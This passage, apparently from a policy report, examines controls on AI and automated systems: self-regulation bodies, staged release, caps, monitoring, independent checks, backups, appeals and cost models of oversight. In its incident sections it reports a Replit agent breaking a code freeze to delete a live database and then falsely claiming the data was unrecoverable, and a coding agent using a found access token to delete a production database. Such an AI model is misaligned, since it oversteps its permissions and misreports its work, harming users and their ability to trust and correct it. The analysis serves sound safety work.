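INPO lasted because it acquired its own staff and a steady income, so it would still send inspectors even when newspapers weren't covering nuclear safety. It began with a budget of $11 million and plans for 200 professionals. By 2010 it had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, and paid salaries that matched the industry's.

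The expense of leaving INPO also mattered. The chemical industry started its own programme, Responsible Care, after a leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The National Commission credits pressure between executives for the programme's success. But *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared American chemical companies' emissions and found that members of the programme had improved more slowly than non-members. At that time, members did not have to pass an outside inspection.

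In 2004 the SEC let the largest investment banks assess many of their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, after Bear Stearns collapsed, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

The White House accord currently looks more like these two programmes than like INPO. That could change if insurers required an audit before covering a developer, or if customers refused to buy from unaudited companies. INPO is also formally a private arrangement, and much of its authority comes from the insurer and the NRC.

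Competition could make an AI version of INPO harder to run. American utilities in 1979 mostly had local monopolies, so an executive could help a rival's plant without losing customers. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* doubted that oil companies could copy the model directly, because they are more numerous and varied, worry about exposing trade secrets and could break competition law by acting together. Leading AI developers are far fewer, which helps, but they compete directly and guard their methods closely.

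*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which examines insurance for advanced AI, discusses an economic model that may explain part of the difference. In the model, a company that mainly fears bankruptcy from an accident takes a lot of care, sometimes more than is economically efficient, while one that mainly fears bankruptcy from low profits takes too little. In 1979, the utilities had good reason to fear another accident. An AI developer may fear an accident for a few months after an incident and then go back to worrying about its competitors.

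A lasting control also needs someone to repair it. The trading halts introduced in 2010 caused problems in 2015, but they survived because the exchanges and the SEC had a standing process for changing them. China's regulators withdrew a rule that failed within days. A control written quickly after a crisis is likely to contain mistakes, so the ability to revise it may matter as much as the first version.

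A pause can lead to lasting change if it gives people time to build controls. The NRC's 1979 licensing pause was temporary, but the companies waiting for licences couldn't end it. They had to satisfy the regulator, and its new requirements stayed in force after licensing resumed. OpenAI set the conditions for its own pauses and judges whether it has met them. The September 20 incident came about three weeks after OpenAI started the large training run it had held back in August. The new safeguards may still have prevented other incidents or helped staff notice this one sooner, but nobody outside the company had to approve them before training resumed. The auditors promised in the White House accord could provide that approval, if a company had to wait for it and couldn't dismiss them for withholding it.

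## Which controls reduce the risk, and when are they worth their cost?

An organisation can add most controls without waiting for a crisis or a law. Staged release and caps limit how many people an error reaches, and monitoring shortens the time until somebody notices it. Halts and independent checks keep an error from taking effect, while backups make it easier to undo. Logs and appeals help affected people get wrong records corrected. There is little direct evidence on how well each control works with AI, and much of the available evidence comes from single incidents or from ordinary software.

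### Limiting how many people an error reaches

In a staged release, an organisation gives a new version to a small group first and extends it only if nothing goes wrong. If the benefits office tried a new version on 500 of its 50,000 households, a fault that affected 6% of households would harm about 30 instead of 3,000.

The security company CrowdStrike skipped this step on July 19, 2024, when it sent a faulty update of ordinary software to its customers' Windows computers all at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike then promised to release such updates in stages.

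A staged release that starts with a small group can miss rare faults. A fault that affects one household in 10,000 has only about a 5% chance of appearing in a group of 500. A staged release also wouldn't have prevented the doubled wages, because the payroll company changed its files after the system was in use. A cap would have helped more. If the payment system had blocked the agent from cutting more than 500 payments a night without a manager's approval, the agent would have stopped at 500. But if managers approve every request to exceed the cap, or the agent can continue the next night, all 3,000 households still lose their money within a week. Software also has to enforce the cap. Knight Capital had a $2 million limit on an account, but its software didn't enforce it.

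### Noticing an error sooner

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone monitors results across many cases and changes the system. A caseworker would probably miss the doubled wages, but an analyst comparing monthly totals could easily see them. If the 3,000 households earn about as much as the others, doubling their wages raises the total by 6%. The same fault in 30 households would raise it by only 0.06%, which nobody would notice, so the office also needs to redo a random sample of cases by hand.

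How much people need to check an AI's work by hand depends on the type of work. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report funded by the Australian government, point out that programs can verify software and its errors surface quickly, whereas a qualified person has to verify legal work. Benefit decisions are closer to legal work, so an organisation whose AI monitoring works well for code can't assume that it will work as well for claims.

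Staff can also report near misses, which are errors caught before they do harm. These reports help the office estimate how often the system errs, separately from how often its errors hurt people. Srivastava and Sah note that aviation has a mature confidential reporting system, while reporting in healthcare AI is less standardised. They add that most schemes for classifying AI incidents don't record how automated the system was, which makes it hard to test whether more automation leads to more harm.

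Alarms and reports achieve nothing unless somebody acts on them, as Knight Capital's unheeded e-mails showed.

### Stopping an error before it takes effect

A halt stops further errors while staff look for the cause. Share-trading halts worked without trouble in March 2020 but caused damage in August 2015, so an office should decide beforehand what connected systems will do while its AI system is off.

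Independent checks aim to catch errors one at a time. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of AI agents and also judged which controls could have observed the error and reached the part of the system it had affected.

| Control | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
| A goal, limits and permissions fixed before the task starts | 67% |
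| Rechecking beliefs against the actual files or systems | 43% |
| A rule that stops an agent that is getting nowhere | 40% |
| A record of where each stored fact came from | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |

These percentages show where a control might help, but they don't measure how many failures it would prevent, because Wang and colleagues did not rerun the tasks with the controls in place. An AI model also made the judgements. Flagging a problem rarely fixed it in these runs, so an independent judge needs the power to block an action. In the benefits office, the judge would also need a source of information other than the payroll file.

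### How an agent deleted a live database

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app by describing what he wanted in ordinary language and letting an AI agent from the software company Replit write the program. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database. The database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr, the business community Lemkin founded.

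Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and no software enforced it. The version he was testing also shared a database with the live version, which he hadn't expected. When some of the agent's queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands on that database.

Fortune (2025) reports that when asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had panicked and broken explicit instructions. A language model generated this reply, so it is poor evidence of why the agent ran the commands. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and got it back, but a user who trusted the agent might have given up.

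Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. The same month, Replit released a test version of a new design that separates the development database, where the agent works, from the production database, which holds live data (Digital Watch, *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*).

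According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can read a copy of the production data but can't modify the original. Changes the agent makes to the structure of the development database reach production only when the user publishes the app. The user can first test them on a temporary copy, and then has to approve them. Users can also restore the production database to an earlier point, up to seven days back on one of the paid plans, according to Replit's *Data recovery*.

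Separating the development and live databases is a much stronger control than eleven warnings because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions. It lowers the propagation probability, since a mistake in development no longer destroys live data. But it still relies partly on the user, because if the agent renames a column and the user doesn't confirm the change as a rename when publishing, the live data in that column is lost. Some older apps that users had copied from others kept sharing a database until Replit shut those databases down on June 8, 2026. SaaStr complained that Replit's planned chat-only mode, in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them, would not be a real freeze.

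### Making an error cheaper to undo

A similar deletion in April 2026 shows why an undo function has to cover every route to the data. PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent deleted the company's production database in a single request, causing a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

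The database was on Railway, a cloud hosting company. Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's computer. The token gave it control of the whole account, although Railway also offers tokens with narrower access. Someone deleting the database through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used an older programming interface that deleted it immediately.

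PocketOS's founder said the backups were gone too. Railway says they only looked unavailable after the deletion, and that it also keeps disaster-recovery copies at another site. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reports. Railway's post promotes its own tools, so its assurance that agents can't go rogue through its newer connection needs independent testing.

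A backup also needs to be out of reach of whatever might destroy the original. In 2024 Google Cloud accidentally deleted an Australian fund's systems, though AI wasn't involved. Google's copies in other regions didn't protect the fund, but a backup with another provider did, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024).

A benefits office has to keep paying households while its system is down, as well as restore its records. To prepare, it could have caseworkers calculate benefits for 1,000 households by hand every month. At 15 minutes each, this would take 250 hours a month and occupy roughly two full-time caseworkers. They would stay in practice, keep the manual procedure up to date and provide a random sample for monitoring. During an outage, two people couldn't calculate benefits for all 50,000 households, but they could handle the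 most urgent cases and train others.

### Letting people correct the record

A claimant who disputes a decision needs to know which data the office used, so a useful appeal depends on a good log.

The log should come from the software that carried out the actions, because an agent's own account can be false, as the Replit agent's answer about recovery was. If the payment system records every change and the tax authority records every debt notice, the office can reconstruct what happened without relying on the agent's explanation.

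Appeals fail if few people use them or if each one corrects only one case. Robodebt claimants won appeals for years while the government kept using the same method. The benefits office could require its named owner to search for similar cases after every successful appeal. One claimant with a doubled payslip would then lead staff to the other 2,999 households. The Post Office and benefits scandals are strong evidence of the harm that can follow when people can't correct a record, but they don't show how much of it a better appeal process would have prevented.

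### When does it pay to check every decision?

In the larger benefits office, which makes a million decisions a year, an error costs £1,900 on average without checks (a 95% chance of a £2,000 repair) and £20 with them (a 10% chance of a £200 repair). Checking saves £1,880 per error. If each check takes 15 minutes and a caseworker costs £20 an hour, a check costs £5, and checking every decision costs £5 million a year.

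| Error rate | Errors a year | Saved by checking | Cost of checking | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | £18.8 million | £5 million | £13.8 million gained |
| 0.27% | about 2,660 | £5 million | £5 million | About even |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | £1.88 million | £5 million | £3.12 million lost |

The break-even error rate is £5 ÷ £1,880, or about 0.27%. It would double if caseworkers cost £40 an hour.

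The result depends even more on how well people check. Suppose caseworkers are rushed and miss 70% of errors, and each missed error costs the full £2,000 because nobody finds it early. The checks then reduce the share of errors that take effect by only 25 percentage points, which saves £500 per error. The break-even error rate rises to 1%, so an office with 1% errors would spend £5 million to save £5 million.

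An office can check only the cases most likely to contain errors. Suppose it can identify a fifth of its cases that contain 80% of the errors. At an overall error rate of 1%, checking that fifth costs £1 million and saves about £15 million. Checking the rest would cost another £4 million and save £3.76 million, slightly less than it would cost. Even at an overall error rate of 0.1%, checking the riskiest fifth would cost £1 million and save £1.5 million.

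Sweden's successful MASAI trial of breast screening used targeted checks of this kind. The AI sorted mammograms by risk, and one radiologist read most of them while two read those with the highest scores. But the Dutch benefits scandal shows that a risk score can also lead officials to suspect members of a minority, so an office that uses one should check who gets selected and what happens to them.

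The office also needs to know its error rate, and the sample of 50 cases a week is too small to measure it. Over a year, the sample would contain about three errors at a rate of 0.1% and seven at 0.27%, a difference that chance could explain. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 10 errors at the lower rate and 27 at the higher one. It would cost £50,000, or 1% of the cost of checking everything.

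### The cheapest level of automation

Srivastava and Sah give a general version of this comparison. For each level of automation A, they add the cost of running the system, the cost of human oversight and the expected loss from errors:

total cost(A) = running cost(A) + oversight cost(A) + P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

More automation usually saves staff time but lets more errors through. The cheapest level is where a small further increase in automation would add as much expected loss as it saves in running and oversight costs. In mathematical terms, the slope of the total cost is zero:

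slope of running cost + slope of oversight cost + P(F) × E[S | H] × slope of P(H | F, A) = 0

For example, suppose oversight costs £5 × (1 − A) per decision, the running cost is the same at every level, and a harmful error costs £2,000. Suppose the propagation probability is 0.1 + 0.85 × A², so it rises from 10% with full review to 95% with full automation. With an error rate of 1%, the slope is −5 + 34 × A, so the cheapest level is about 0.15. At 0.2%, it is about 0.74. At 0.1%, the cost is still falling at full automation, so the office would save money by removing all the checks.

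If the first small reduction in oversight lets most errors through and later reductions add few, the point with zero slope can be the most expensive level of oversight. The cheapest would then be full review or full automation. Srivastava and Sah rule this out by assuming that the propagation probability rises ever more steeply as oversight falls, but nobody has measured whether it does.

They also claim that highly automated organisations should move money from improving accuracy to improving oversight. Their formula alone doesn't establish this, because halving the error rate and halving the propagation probability reduce the loss equally, so the better investment is whichever is cheaper. Oversight may well be cheaper in an organisation that has almost none, since the first controls are often simple, such as an enforced cap or a second person who checks an installation.

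### Why repair costs can't price a wrongful conviction

At an error rate of 0.1%, the office would save £3.12 million a year by not checking. But checking stops 850 errors a year from taking effect. If one in 1,000 of the errors that take effect leads to a wrongful conviction for benefit fraud, checking would prevent 0.85 wrongful convictions a year. By dropping the checks, the office would in effect decide that preventing one wrongful conviction isn't worth about £3.7 million.

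The calculation counts what the office pays but leaves out the harm to the person who goes to prison. If the victim never proves their innocence, the office pays nothing to repair the error, so the worst outcome looks like the least expensive. Compensation doesn't solve this. Victims of the Post Office scandal have received large payments, but money can't give back years spent in prison or a parent who died before the courts cleared their child's name. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that comparing financial losses with injuries to patients requires a common scale, but they don't provide one.

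An organisation should require independent evidence before it accuses anyone, and use the cost calculation to choose the cheapest way to get that evidence. One reasonable objection is that governments already put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death, for instance when they decide which roads to improve. Courts also accept some risk of convicting innocent people, because the only way to avoid it entirely is to convict nobody. But the risk on a road is small and spread among people who also benefit from the road, whereas the state convicts a particular person. The law gives that person a right to a fair hearing even when the hearing costs more than it saves.

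### The case against heavy control

People make mistakes too, so an AI system with its controls should be compared with the process it would replace. In Michigan, 44% of the reviewed fraud findings that involved staff were wrong. A rule that blocks an accurate system can leave a worse process in place.

Gaube and colleagues point out that human overseers also sometimes make a system's results less accurate or more biased. Suppose the system is wrong 0.1% of the time and the caseworkers wrongly change one in 500 correct decisions. Their checks would then stop 850 errors but create about 2,000.

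Delay also harms people. The US Government Accountability Office (2020) found that between 2008 and 2019, about 110,000 people died before receiving a final decision on their disability-benefit appeals. Many were already seriously ill, so waiting may not have caused their deaths, but they spent their last months without a decision. If the delay from checking every case costs the average household £2 in overdraft and late-rent fees, the break-even error rate in the benefits office rises from 0.27% to 0.37%.

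Controls can turn into paperwork, as happened to some extent with a surgical checklist. Haynes and colleagues (2009) studied eight hospitals around the world and found that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when teams began using it. Ontario later told its hospitals to adopt such checklists, and they reported very high compliance. But Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall in deaths across 101 of these hospitals. Neither study randomly assigned hospitals to use the checklist, and Ontario's death rate was already low. One plausible explanation for the different results is that some teams in Ontario ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist was meant to prompt.

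AI with controls has outperformed the older process in some critical work, such as breast screening, and driverless taxis are another promising example. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles and estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The researchers worked for Waymo, and their estimate depends on how well they matched the two groups' roads and crash reporting. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the driving software from that of controls such as Waymo's gradual expansion from city to city. Still, banning such cars until they never crashed would probably have led to more injuries.

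These arguments favor proportionate controls over having none. A nightly cap on payment cuts has almost no cost and delays nobody on an ordinary night. Checking all million decisions by hand is expensive and slow, and at low error rates it may do more harm than good.

### What NIST and ISO ask for

Organisations that want a general guide often turn to the AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year.

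NIST's voluntary framework has four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers a system's purpose and possible effects, "measure" covers testing and monitoring, and "manage" covers the response to risks. The framework's recommendations include letting people appeal and override decisions, and assigning responsibility for switching off a system that performs badly.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and an outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets them. The organisation has to assess risks and effects on people, assign roles, audit itself and correct failures. An annex lists 38 controls, including event logs and a way for outsiders to report harm. The organisation can leave out some controls if it justifies doing so.

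Neither document sets a maximum error rate or a general rule for which decisions need a person's approval. Srivastava and Sah add that neither formally links the level of automation to expected harm, though they are promoting their own formula as the solution. A benefits office could probably follow either document and still fail to compare this month's wage total with last month's, if its risk assessment had missed that hazard.

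No published study seems to compare harm in organisations that follow either document with harm in similar organisations that don't. Such a study would be hard to do because careful organisations are more likely to seek certification. Evidence from other industries is mixed, with better results at the regularly inspected nuclear plants than in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

A buyer should therefore treat an AI supplier's certificate as evidence that the supplier has a process for managing risk, and ask separately whether the controls work. For example, the benefits office could ask how many planted errors the supplier's reviewers caught last month, when staff last tested the halt, and how long they took to restore the records.
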